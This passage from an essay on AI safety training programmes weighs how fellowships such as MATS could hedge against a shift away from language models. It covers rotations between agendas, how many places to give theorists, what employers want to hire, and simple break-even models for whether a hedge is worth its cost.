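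The two-week figure is only an assumption, so the table shows how the productive weeks change if the start-up is shorter or longer.

| Design | One-week start-up | Two-week start-up | Three-week start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-week project | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Two one-week samples, then an eight-week project | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Two five-week projects | 4 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 2 + 2 |

If start-up takes one week, equal rotations give more total productive time than sampling (eight weeks against seven). If it takes three weeks, they give less. But the totals make equal rotations look better than they are. Three weeks is enough to get a first result but perhaps not to find out that it was wrong, and some employers already complain that three-month projects are too short to judge whether someone can work independently. I think a ten-week programme should probably use equal rotations only if it aims to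 teach several methods and doesn't need its fellows to produce research.

Short sampling has a better case, but it isn't cheap either. Suppose that a project on an agenda that suits the fellow badly is worth half as much as one that suits them well, and, generously, that sampling always prevents a bad match. A fellow who samples gets six good weeks. If a share q of the fellows who don't sample end up badly matched, their eight weeks are worth on average

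8 × (1 − q/2)

This equals six when q is 50%. So in a ten-week fellowship, sampling is worthwhile only if more than half of the fellows would otherwise end up on the wrong agenda. If the week spent sampling the chosen agenda also counts as half of its start-up, the fellow gets seven good weeks and the threshold falls to 25%.

The calculation changes for a fellow who goes on to a six-month extension in the same stream. Over 36 weeks, a fellow has 34 productive weeks without sampling and 32 with it, so sampling is worthwhile if about 12% of fellows would otherwise be badly matched, which seems likely. But this assumes that a badly matched fellow can't move during the extension, and a programme could let people move when it starts.

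This is why a planned switch looks like the most promising of the three designs. A fellow who completes a ten-week project and then changes agenda for a 26-week extension has 32 productive weeks, after two weeks of start-up on each agenda, against 34 for one who stays. That is a loss of about 6%, and the fellow still has a finished project to show employers. If a distant agenda needs six weeks of start-up instead of two, the loss rises to about 18%. Neither figure includes the depth the fellow would have gained by staying, which the Soviet evidence suggests could be of considerable value while the field is moving fast. Retraining people after a change may also take less productive time than moving them before it.

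A programme could try this without moving everyone. It could follow Mount Sinai's practice of having mentors and trainees discuss, from about the third week, whether the trainee should stay, with "no" treated as an ordinary answer. It could keep a few extension places for fellows who want to change, including some in streams whose methods would still work if transformers were replaced. Fellows who had already done serious research on another agenda before joining could skip the move, much as Mount Sinai lets some students count earlier research in place of a rotation.

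## Dividing places between theoretical and empirical trainees

Trainees who move between agendas learn each one in less depth. A programme can also hedge against a change of paradigm by letting every trainee specialise, but in different areas. If 90 fellows specialise in language models and ten study problems that would arise with any kind of AI, some of them will have knowledge that still applies whatever developers build next.

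The designer then has to decide how many places to give people whose skills few employers currently want, and check that those people are working on something different.

### Why spread people across agendas?

The economist Richard Nelson made the basic case in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). He showed that an aircraft developer with several possible designs can save money by starting on several at once and dropping the weaker ones later, rather than building only the most promising one. This works best when the first estimates are unreliable, the early stages cost much less than the later ones, and a little work reveals a lot about which design is best.

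AI safety meets the first two conditions. Nobody can reliably predict which agenda will matter, and a ten-week fellowship costs little compared with a research career. The third is harder to meet, because a short project can show that a method fails on today's models but not which method will work on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. A programme that supports unusual agendas therefore has to keep some of them going for years without knowing which to drop.

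The benefit also depends on the agendas failing for different reasons. If a programme has n streams, and each has an independent chance p of producing something important, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten streams at 20% each, this is 89%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about AI, which has a chance c of failing and ruining them all. The chance of at least one success becomes

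(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If the chance of a paradigm change is 6% a year, it is 27% over five years. With c at 27%, the ten streams together have a 65% chance of success, and adding more streams of the same kind cannot raise that above 73%. Replacing two of the ten with streams that don't need the assumption raises the chance of success to 75%. If each replacement has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the overall chance still rises to 68%, but it falls below 65% if each has less than about a 6% chance.

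These figures are illustrative, since a change would rarely make a stream completely useless. They still show that an unusual agenda can deserve a place even if it is less promising than the one it replaces, though there is a limit to how unpromising it can be.

### Would researchers spread out on their own?

If researchers divided themselves sensibly between agendas, a programme could admit the best applicants regardless of agenda. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that rather selfish motives might lead researchers to do so.

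Suppose ten scientists can use either of two methods to find a molecule's structure. Method A has a 50% chance of working if all ten use it and a 49% chance if nine do. Method B has an 8% chance with one person. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, moving one scientist to B raises the group's chance from 50% to about 53%. But scientists who only want to use the method most likely to work will all choose A. A scientist who wants the credit has a reason to switch to B, because each of the ten has only about a 5% chance of getting the credit through A, while someone working alone on B has up to an 8% chance. Wanting credit can therefore lead scientists to divide the work better than they would if they cared only about the truth.

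Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that this priority rule divides people between strong and weak research programmes more efficiently than rewarding everyone whose programme succeeds, because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

Both arguments assume that scientists know roughly how likely each method is to work and how many other people are using it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, reports that the models no longer support Strevens's conclusion about priority when two key assumptions are slightly weakened. The assumptions look especially weak in AI safety. Estimates of an agenda's chances differ enormously, and a trainee's immediate reward is a job, which usually goes to someone who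 fits an existing team. A newcomer who picks an uncrowded agenda may find that nobody is hiring for it.

*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that the distribution of effort also depends on institutions inside and outside science. A fellowship is one such institution, and it can reserve places for an agenda that self-interested applicants would avoid.

A training programme may also have to protect its places for theoretical and empirical trainees from a consensus that forms too early. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who were choosing between two methods and could see some of their colleagues' results. When everyone saw all the results, a few unlucky early ones could lead the whole group to abandon the better method. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but chose the better method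 more often. Making the researchers more stubborn had a similar benefit, although groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected stayed divided for too long.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that limiting communication helps mainly when a problem is hard, with few researchers, small experiments, and two methods that are nearly equally good. Theoretical AI safety probably counts as hard, because it has few researchers and hardly any decisive experiments. This supports letting theorists persist with an agenda after the rest of the field has lost interest, but not cutting them off from other people's results.

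A research group may benefit from having some people look for new approaches and others develop existing ones, but Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, notes that this benefit has been surprisingly hard to prove in a formal model. Weisberg and Muldoon's earlier simulation suggested that a group made up entirely of explorers, the people who look for new approaches, would do best. In Thoma's model, a mixed group does better, provided that researchers can move far enough from their current topic and know enough about work unlike their own. None of these models gives a percentage of explorers that a programme could copy, but they can help identify the conditions under which a mixed group works.

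### MATS's portfolio

Rocket and colleagues explain that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort, and that MATS wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets" in case some agendas fail or turn out to depend on one another. When MATS chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered whether an agenda could start a paradigm shift if the field needed one. It also considered its own effect on the field, since it had about 60 fellows when there were only about 500 technical safety researchers.

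The resulting cohort was less diverse than this suggests. Interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations, and 37% concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Of the 63 fellows, only about five (8%) worked on agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason) and about two (3%) on formal verification. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to move places to evaluations, control and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check). It also planned an advisory board to help choose mentors.

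MATS reports that by the next winter, 87 people had applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to have 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten, mostly in their own areas, and the median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7. It also accepted some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to counter any bias among the advisers. For neglected areas, it gave special attention to ratings from specialists.

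| Track | Applicants | Mentors accepted | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

"Agency" here covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and related work, and is the closest of the five tracks to a theory track. Its acceptance rate was close to the overall average of 44%, so the advisers don't seem to have excluded theory. But its mentors each took on fewer fellows than mentors in the technical tracks, and it received 13% of the places.

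The change corrected the imbalance that MATS had identified, as interpretability fell from about 44% of fellows to 23%. But interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control together made up 76% of this cohort, compared with 79% of the earlier one, and most research in all these areas uses present-day language models. MATS had spread its fellows much more evenly within the current paradigm while hardly reducing its reliance on that paradigm. The categories are broad and may not match exactly from year to year, but a programme that only counted agendas would have missed this continued reliance.

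### Who chooses the mentors?

The rule for accepting lower-rated applicants is sensible, because a panel's average rating tends to favour work that most of the panel already understands. Six of the twelve advisers worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on some kind of interpretability, and one on agent foundations, with many working in several areas. But when a subject has only one specialist, "special attention" to specialists could let one person decide which theorists get in.

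At first, MATS published only statistics about its advisers' backgrounds and kept their names private so that they could rate people honestly without fear of a backlash. One commenter objected that the statistics gave readers too little information to audit the process, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. MATS later named ten of the twelve, along with five more who joined for summer 2025. At least two of the newcomers, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, had previously mentored MATS fellows on cooperation between AI systems. Naming advisers but keeping their individual ratings private seems a reasonable compromise, because readers can now check who is missing from the panel.

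Funders also influence the choice. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said that MATS had tried from the start to understand how its main funder, Coefficient Giving, made decisions, and then to build a better version of the process. It assembled a committee that included the experts the funder consulted or would have consulted. The host called this a red or perhaps orange flag, because MATS appeared to be choosing mentors according to what would get funded. Kidd replied that in the early days MATS and the funder had talked more about which research to support, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had made its own choices and the funder had trusted its process. He added that some of the smaller funders are more selective about the research they want MATS to support.

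The reply addresses the charge of direct control better than the problem of shared judgement. A funder and a programme that consult the same experts will tend to overlook the same agendas, even if neither puts pressure on the other. Both would then reject someone with an unfashionable theory on the strength of the same experts' opinion.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd compared MATS to a hedge fund, or more likely an index fund. An index fund protects investors from choosing one bad company, but it falls with the market. A portfolio based on the average opinion of leading researchers has a similar weakness, since most of them work on language models.

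By then the selection committee had grown to between 20 and 40 people, and MATS was still adding what Kidd called "diversity picks". Kidd said the current programme was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. The committee had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its members work on governance. Kidd thought one reason was that it is harder to see what governance researchers should do next. Theory about systems that nobody has built has the same disadvantage, so a programme that wants any of it will probably need to reserve places.

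### What the 2026 theory streams assume

MATS has since reorganised its tracks around how people work. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven: empirical, theory, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. It names 37 mentors or teams under empirical and six under theory, and four of those six appear under both. These are counts of streams, not places, and some streams take many more fellows than others, but theory is clearly a small part of the programme.

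MATS says its theory track seeks lasting conceptual progress on problems that will still matter when AI is far more capable. A theory could meet that standard and still be of little use after a change of paradigm. The track's own page describes eight streams, two more than the overview, and their assumptions differ a good deal.

| What the stream studies | What it assumes about AI | Main object of study |
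|---|---|---|
| When one learner with limited computing power should trust another | The system learns and makes decisions | Any agent |
| How agents model, threaten and merge with one another | There are several agents, or one made up of several | Any agent |
| When a system can prove that its output is correct | Its task has a correct answer that someone can define | Any system that produces answers |
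| What would give an AI moral status | Very little, until the theory has to be applied | Any possible mind |
| How networks that predict sequences represent the world | Developers train the system to predict | Neural networks, with some wider theory |
| How to improve AI's reasoning on questions with no clear answer | People can give the system arguments and judge its replies | Mainly language models |
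| How to explain a network's behaviour from its internal mechanism | The system is a neural network that researchers can inspect | Neural networks |
| Why trained networks become misaligned, forget things or exploit their rewards | Deep learning, including today's methods of fine-tuning | Neural networks |

The first four streams would lose least if developers abandoned neural networks. In the stream on proofs, for example, mentors use the theory of proof systems, in which a checker can verify an answer without trusting whoever produced it or knowing how they found it. They also test their intuitions with experiments on current models, but those results would become outdated much sooner than the theorems. The stream on moral status would also stay relevant, but it mainly concerns what people might owe to AI, so it would do little to replace lost research on preventing harm.

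The last two streams depend on neural networks, just as an interpretability experiment does. The final one builds simplified mathematical models of effects that researchers have seen in trained networks. If a new kind of AI didn't show those effects, a fellow would still know the methods from statistical physics but would no longer have those effects to study. The stream on sequence prediction falls between the two extremes, because part of its theory concerns what any good predictor would have to represent.

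A project's place in the table can also depend on what the fellow chooses to study. MATS's *George Robinson* describes a related London stream that grew out of theoretical work on interpretability. Its fellows can look for ways to estimate quantities from a system's mechanism instead of by random sampling, or they can study heuristic arguments in mathematics, which needn't involve AI. A designer who classified the stream as a whole would miss this difference.

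The mix also changes quickly. MATS's previous list, for autumn 2026, included a stream on reverse-engineering neural networks and another that applied singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, mostly to interpretability. The newer list has neither. The track's exposure to a paradigm change probably fell as a result, but its name stayed the same, so a funder who looked only at the share of "theory" places would not have noticed.

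Empirical work can survive a change of paradigm better than theory, as with evaluations in the curriculum audit. It would therefore be a mistake to set a quota for theory and assume that it protects the programme against such a change.

Some researchers deliberately question what the rest of the field takes for granted. Shallow Review's *Theory* lists seven papers on "high-actuation spaces", an agenda motivated by the worry that interpretability and alignment research assume computation has a stable physical basis, namely linear algebra on graphics chips. Later AI might run on something quite different, such as hardware modelled on the brain. The agenda may not succeed, but it would add more diversity to most programmes than another theory of neural networks would.

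### Who would hire them?

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, for MATS) draws on 31 interviews from early 2024 with researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It divides safety researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and improve existing agendas. Connectors link theory to experiment and create new agendas. Amplifiers know enough about research to be useful as researchers, but contribute most by managing people and projects.

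Most organisations wanted Iterators, and the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments for them to run. Small organisations usually formed around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second Connector, while those with roughly 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers. In the comments, one of the report's writers said many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, which would make Connectors only about 2% or 3% of new people. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become Connectors, and yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones.

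Connectors differ from theorists, however, in that most can design and run experiments, and they use theory to decide which ones are worth doing. Prospects looked worse for pure theorists, because yams and colleagues believed there were few opportunities in theory that wasn't closely tied to existing kinds of AI. Demand for Connectors is therefore not evidence that someone will hire a specialist in ideal agents.

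The interviews also measured what existing organisations wanted, which is different from what the field needs. One commenter compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People who found new organisations don't fill vacancies, so a survey of employers will underestimate the value of potential founders. Universities were a partial exception even in 2024. Their representatives also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the companies did and saw the transformer as only one of several viable approaches to AI.

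In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 more hiring managers, research leads and funders. According to MATS, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. This fits the evidence that AI designs experiments well but is worse at choosing which question to study.

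The forecast comes from a small group, though, and MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. The 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs anyway. In the January interview, Kidd expected Amplifiers to be the most wanted type within a year or two. Kidd also said "no one is hiring these people" about Connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organisations. Both predictions could be true, since demand for Connectors could rise a lot and still be small.

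A rise in demand for Connectors might not help theorists much either. AI can now both write code and prove difficult theorems, so a fellow whose main skill is proof could face the same competition as one whose main skill is programming. Deciding what to prove is more secure work. MATS's theory page treats finding the right formalisation as part of the research, and this may be what training should emphasise.

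### Can a programme keep the theorists it trains?

Training theorists whom nobody hires is hard on them and a poor hedge. A theorist who has left for a job in finance may not be available when the paradigm changes, and will have forgotten some of what they knew. Suppose a programme trains ten theorists and a quarter of those remaining leave the field each year. After five years, about 2.4 are left. If it trains only five but finds them jobs stable enough that only a tenth leave each year, about three are left. Under these assumptions, stable jobs after the fellowship matter more than extra training places.

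Theory also takes longer. MATS expects many of its theory fellows to go on refining their results after the programme, and pure Connectors often need a long time before they produce useful work. Judging them by their first ten weeks would select for quick projects that are probably closer to existing research. For Connectors, yams and colleagues suggest treating MATS more like a residency than a bootcamp. MATS has since launched a Residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious agenda. It could give some theorists time to establish themselves, though they will still need somewhere to work afterwards.

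Another sign of demand is that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project includes learning theory among its research areas. The institute says that understanding how training shapes a system's behaviour could help researchers control it. This is encouraging for people who study learning, but less so for those who study agents in general. Some former fellows have also created their own jobs. Kidd counts Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex among the Connectors who came through MATS, and both organisations now supply mentors or research ideas to others. However, successful founders are easier to name than failed ones, and the interview includes no figure for those who tried and failed.

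The safest recruits may be people who don't depend on a safety organisation for a job. A mathematician with a university post, or a doctoral student whose supervisor supports the work, can keep a neglected agenda going through several years of low demand. The Iliad Intensive already looks for people with such backgrounds. Kidd expects most new agendas to come from people who are already experts in another area, and advises strong Iterators not to give up their work to look for a new paradigm. Taking only established academics would exclude talented people without that security, so programmes should offer some of them long-term funding instead.

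A compromise is to train people who can do both. MATS concluded from the 2024 interviews that it should favour Iterators, partly because experienced ones often do well in roles meant for Connectors. A fellow could run experiments on language models for a living while developing a theory that would still be useful after those models are replaced. Such people are easier to employ, but they may never find time for the theory. They can supplement a few full-time theorists but probably not replace them.

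### Setting the shares

A designer could set the shares in five steps:

1. For each stream, write down what its methods assume about AI, using the same questions as in the curriculum audit. Ask a specialist from outside the stream to check the list.
2. Add up the places that depend on each assumption. Count places instead of streams, because one large stream can outweigh several small ones.
3. Set a minimum number of places that would survive the failure of each common assumption. Both theoretical and empirical streams can count towards it.
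4. Limit the places in hard-to-employ specialities to the number of people who could plausibly find at least two years of funded work. Ask universities and funders before admitting the cohort, and tell applicants what they said.
5. Have at least two specialists rate each application from a neglected area, including one who doesn't advise the programme's main funder. Record which mentors got in for the sake of diversity, so that someone can later compare their fellows' work with the rest.

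An imaginary fellowship with 40 places illustrates the first three steps. The table shows how many places in each stream depend on four assumptions.

| Stream (places) | Transformers | Gradient descent | System fixed after release | Readable language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer circuits (8) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Language-model evaluations (10) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
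| AI control using text monitors (8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Theory of deep learning (4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory of agents (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (40)** | **8** | **12** | **18** | **24** |

A fifth of these places are theoretical, but only a tenth rest on none of the four assumptions. The largest shared risk is that AI will stop reading and writing in ordinary language, which would affect 24 places, whereas eight depend on the transformer. Giving the four deep-learning theory places to the theory of agents would reduce the number that depend on gradient descent from 12 to eight, but would not change the number that depend on language. Moving four places from language-model evaluations to tests of robots or game-playing systems would reduce that number to 20 and keep the fellows in empirical work that more employers understand.

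The table treats each dependence as all or nothing, but a programme could use the half-points from the curriculum audit instead. It should also add assumptions that nobody in the cohort has thought to question. It could find these by asking a critic of the whole field, such as Byrnes, which streams would still be useful if the critic were right. If none would, the streams share an assumption that is missing from the table.

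About a tenth of places seems a reasonable starting point for the minimum share given to streams that would survive the end of deep learning, though neither the models of scientific labour nor MATS's experience provides a number. A tenth is close to the share MATS already gives to agency research, and in a cohort of 120 it would make a group of 12, large enough for members to criticise one another's work. But it is well above the 2% or 3% that employers seemed to want for Connectors in 2024, so it makes sense only if enough of the 12 can find positions afterwards. If only four can, the programme should admit four and spend the rest of the money on keeping them in the field.

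A small programme needn't copy these proportions. If it has eight places, a single theorist would have no other theorists to work with, and the programme might do better to train only empirical researchers while a neighbouring one covers theory. Hedging against a change of paradigm is a job for the field as a whole, and Hill and colleagues' advice to fund a diverse set of scientists also applies at that level. A funder who supports several programmes can compare the assumptions behind all of them, and may find that programmes that look different depend on the same ones.

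## Calculating whether the hedge is worth its cost

Revising a syllabus, moving a fellow to another agenda and reserving places for theorists are all hedges. They give up some value while language models dominate in order to keep more if something replaces them. A rough calculation can show how likely a replacement has to be for a hedge to be worthwhile. That probability depends heavily on how fast people can retrain.

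### What a hedge costs

Hedged graduates are usually less useful at first, because they know less about their main speciality.

Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026), in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, found signs of this trade-off among 2.4 million American workers on LinkedIn. They used workers' skills before 2023 to predict their careers from 2023 to 2025. Specialised workers tended to be in better-paid occupations, while workers whose skills spanned several fields learned more new skills and changed occupation more often. Workers with unusually broad skills for their degree of specialisation were the most likely to learn new skills, win promotion and move into work less exposed to automation. Perhaps some trainees could broaden their skills without losing much depth. But Carpanelli and colleagues make no causal claim, and able people may simply acquire more kinds of skill.

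A hedge also uses up mentors' time. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* promises fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor, and its *Summer 2026* says two or three hours is not uncommon in the stream run by the Alignment Research Center. Kairos, which runs the SPAR mentorship programme, expects most of its mentors to give between 2 and 15 hours a week. A fellow who changes agenda needs a second mentor, who has to explain a second field from the beginning. Those hours are scarce because AI safety has plenty of junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) concludes from three years of posts about hiring.

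The same shortage can slow down hiring. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and says that employers look for those who can contribute without much supervision. Someone with two partly learned specialities may struggle to compete. An extra six months of job searching would take up 5% of a ten-year career but 17% of a three-year one.

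Finally, the hedge means some research doesn't get done. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts of its four-month fellowship produced papers, although a later University of Chicago notice, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes that figure to a single cohort. A fellow who spends those four months preparing for another paradigm may not produce a paper.

The missing paper might not matter much. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that specific research done decades early could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, because early work can easily address the wrong problem. General resources, such as money, influence and people who can take on whatever turns out to matter, keep their value better. But Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave 2040 or 2050 as their middle estimate for human-level AI. If people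 have only three useful years left, there won't be time to do the postponed research later.

The direct expense is easier to estimate. MATS (2026) pays each fellow in its extension $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 for computing. At those rates, spending two weeks starting a second project costs about $7,200, not counting housing, staff or the mentor.

A designer has to compare all this with the loss from training people for systems that stop mattering. A hedge recovers only part of that loss, and if no new paradigm arrives, the programme will have trained people for systems that never existed.

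### The break-even rule

The costs overlap, since a less useful fellow and a missing paper are partly the same thing, so it's better to combine them in one number than to add them up. Let one unit be a year of work by a specialist under the present paradigm. After a change, the specialist's year is worth only r. A hedged trainee's year is worth 1 − c before the change and q after it. If p is the share of working years that fall after the change, the average year is worth

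specialist: (1 − p) + pr

hedged trainee: (1 − p)(1 − c) + pq

The hedged trainee comes out ahead if p(q − r) is larger than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + q − r)

Suppose that c is 0.15, q is 0.6 and r is 0.3. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. With these values, the hedge takes away 15% of a trainee's output each year until the change and doubles what remains afterwards. The threshold is 0.15 / 0.45, or one third.

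The share p is smaller than the chance that a change happens at all, because a late change leaves little time for the hedge to help. If the annual hazard h is constant and the change can come at any moment during a career of T years, the expected share is

p = 1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

With a hazard of 10%, slightly above the high estimate derived earlier from the age of past advances, there is a 63% chance of a change within ten years. p is only about 0.37, but this is still above one third, so the hedge is worthwhile. It gains 0.3 units in each of the 3.7 expected years after the change, or 1.10 in total, and loses 0.15 in each of the 6.3 expected years before it, or 0.95. The net benefit is about two months of work over a decade.

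Over three years, p is about 0.14. The hedge then gains 0.12 units and loses 0.39, so it isn't worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if work after the change mattered about 3.2 times as much as work before it.

If the hazard is constant, the threshold of a third of working years falling after the change, on average, corresponds to a chance of about 58% that a change happens during the career. This particular hedge isn't worth taking for someone who thinks a change is less likely than that, however long their career.

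### Trying other numbers

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to q − r. If the yearly gain after a change is twice the yearly cost before it, the threshold is one third.

| Yearly cost before the change (c) | Gain after it of 0.1 | Gain of 0.3 | Gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 33% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 45% | 33% |

A designer can compare these thresholds with the expected share of working years after the change:

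| Annual hazard | Three-year career | Ten-year career | Fourteen-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 14% | 18% |
| 6% | 8% | 25% | 32% |
| 9% | 12% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 14% | 37% | 46% |

At a 6% hazard, the more reasonable starting estimate, the example hedge falls just short of being worthwhile over fourteen years and far short over three. If work after the change counts double, the threshold drops from 33% to 20%, and the hedge is worthwhile over ten or fourteen years but still not over three. If that work counts half as much, the threshold rises to 50%, which is higher than any value in the second table. How much to value later work therefore matters to the decision only if careers are likely to be long.

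Nobody knows which career length to use, and relying on a single guess can mislead. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argues that planners should divide their efforts across the whole range of plausible dates for AI that transforms the world. Ord's middle estimate is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. A trainee who faces a 10% hazard and thinks a three-year and a ten-year career equally likely should decline the example hedge, because it would lose 0.27 units in the short career and gain only 0.16 in the long one.

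Ord is more encouraging about slow projects in general. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees roughly a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same essay lists training among the slow projects that are still worthwhile. But that argument is about whether to train people at all. A trainee who accepts permanently lower output in return for protection against a paradigm change produces less for as long as the current paradigm lasts, so the total loss is largest in the futures where the protection is never needed.

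The assumption that the loss is permanent is therefore the weakest part of the example. Many hedges involve only a one-time loss, so a small syllabus change can be worthwhile even when a lasting loss of specialisation would not be. In the curriculum audit, moving four days of teaching left a trainee with about 8½ days of material to learn alone, or roughly 0.04 of a working year. Over ten years with a 10% hazard, the move makes up for that time if it raises a trainee's value after the paradigm change by just one percentage point.

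### What if the specialist retrains?

The rule so far keeps the specialist at 0.3 for the rest of their career, which is too pessimistic because people learn. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that some teams at the leading AI companies say their way of working has "completely changed" in three years. They made that change without having to replace everyone.

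Suppose instead that a specialist can reach the hedged trainee's level, 0.6, after one year of retraining. The hedge then provides only a one-year head start, worth 0.3 units if a change comes. The chance of a change within ten years is 63%, so the expected gain is at most 0.19 units. The hedge still loses 0.95 units, about five times what it gains, although it was narrowly worthwhile when retraining was impossible. To be worthwhile now, it would need to reduce a trainee's output by less than 3% a year.

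Slower retraining helps the hedge less than one might expect:

| Time to retrain | Gain from the hedge over ten years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Two years | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Three years | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Five years | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Never | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The one-year gain is slightly below 0.19 because a change near the end of the career leaves less than a year to use the head start. The hedge would be worthwhile only if retraining took more than six and a half years. For comparison, *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* asks student organisers whether they could become impactful researchers within two or three years, and most of them start with much less experience than a working specialist.

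The table assumes that retraining succeeds completely, but the pivot penalty suggests that some people who switch fields never do as well as those already there. If the specialist closed only half the gap after a year and stayed there, the hedge would gain about 0.64 units, much more than 0.18 but still less than its cost. However, the table also overstates the hedge's gain by treating the specialist as learning nothing useful until the last day of retraining. Someone who improves steadily will lose less.

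### When retraining would be too slow

Retraining is a poor plan if AI goes from the first sign of a new paradigm to superintelligence in a few months or, as Byrnes thinks possible, at most two years. A specialist who needed a year to retrain would miss at least half of the time left to make a difference.

But a sudden takeoff also shortens the time a hedged trainee has to use the advantage. If human work stops mattering two years after the change, the hedge still gives only a one-year head start, and that year would need to be worth about five ordinary years to justify the hedge. If human work stops mattering after six months, the specialist never catches up, but the hedged trainee's work in those six months would need to be worth about ten times as much as usual.

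Weights like these aren't absurd if Byrnes is right about how dangerous the new systems will be and how few people are preparing for them. But someone who believes this has little reason to settle for a trainee who is 15% less specialised. They should want a few people to work on the new kind of system now, as Byrnes does.

A shortage of teachers could also slow retraining, even if each person needs only a year. Suppose 20 people understand the new systems when they arrive, and everyone who learns can then teach others. If each trains five people a year, there will be 720 after two years, more than all of MATS's alumni so far. If each trains only one a year, reaching 640 takes five years. Some researchers would manage without a mentor, and AI tutors may help, but the field can't assume that hundreds of people can retrain as fast as one.

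Specialists fare much better if the change is gradual, because they can retrain while their existing skills are still in demand. They may never fall as low as 0.3, in which case a permanent hedge would be hard to justify at almost any hazard.

### Newcomers who become useful within a year

The assumption that people can retrain in a year is easier to believe if newcomers already learn the present paradigm that fast. People who fund AI safety training report that newcomers, including some university students, often go from first engaging with the subject to doing useful work in less than a year.

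The Anthropic fellowship provides some evidence for this. It lasts four months and takes people regardless of previous experience, though it looks for a strong technical background. Anthropic says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. The company chose the fellows, the projects and whom to hire, so this isn't an independent test of how useful the fellows had become. But an employer that makes an offer after four months presumably expects the person to contribute a lot soon afterwards.

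Older estimates were much longer. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, described a hypothetical nineteen-year path. A local group spends two years developing its activities, two years growing and five years running at full size. Its members then take five years to become capable researchers and do five years of research. A commenter replied that many of the best safety researchers seemed to have done strong work almost immediately, or after about a year. Both could be right, since the commenter was describing the most successful people and Leong was describing a typical member.

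If useful human work is equally likely to last three years or fourteen, a newcomer who needs one year of training can expect 7½ years of useful work. One who needs five can expect 4½, and will do none if the work lasts only three years. Short training programmes are therefore worth funding even if the funder expects AI to take over the research soon, as long as AI doesn't improve faster than the newcomers do. Some people in the field fear that many who start now will never catch up with AI.

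Fast training also weakens the case for hedging. If a programme can produce useful researchers in a year, it can wait to see what replaces language models and then teach that. Its staff, mentors and experience of choosing applicants are general resources of the kind Ord expected to keep their value, but they will do so only if the programme can find new mentors and rewrite its course within months.

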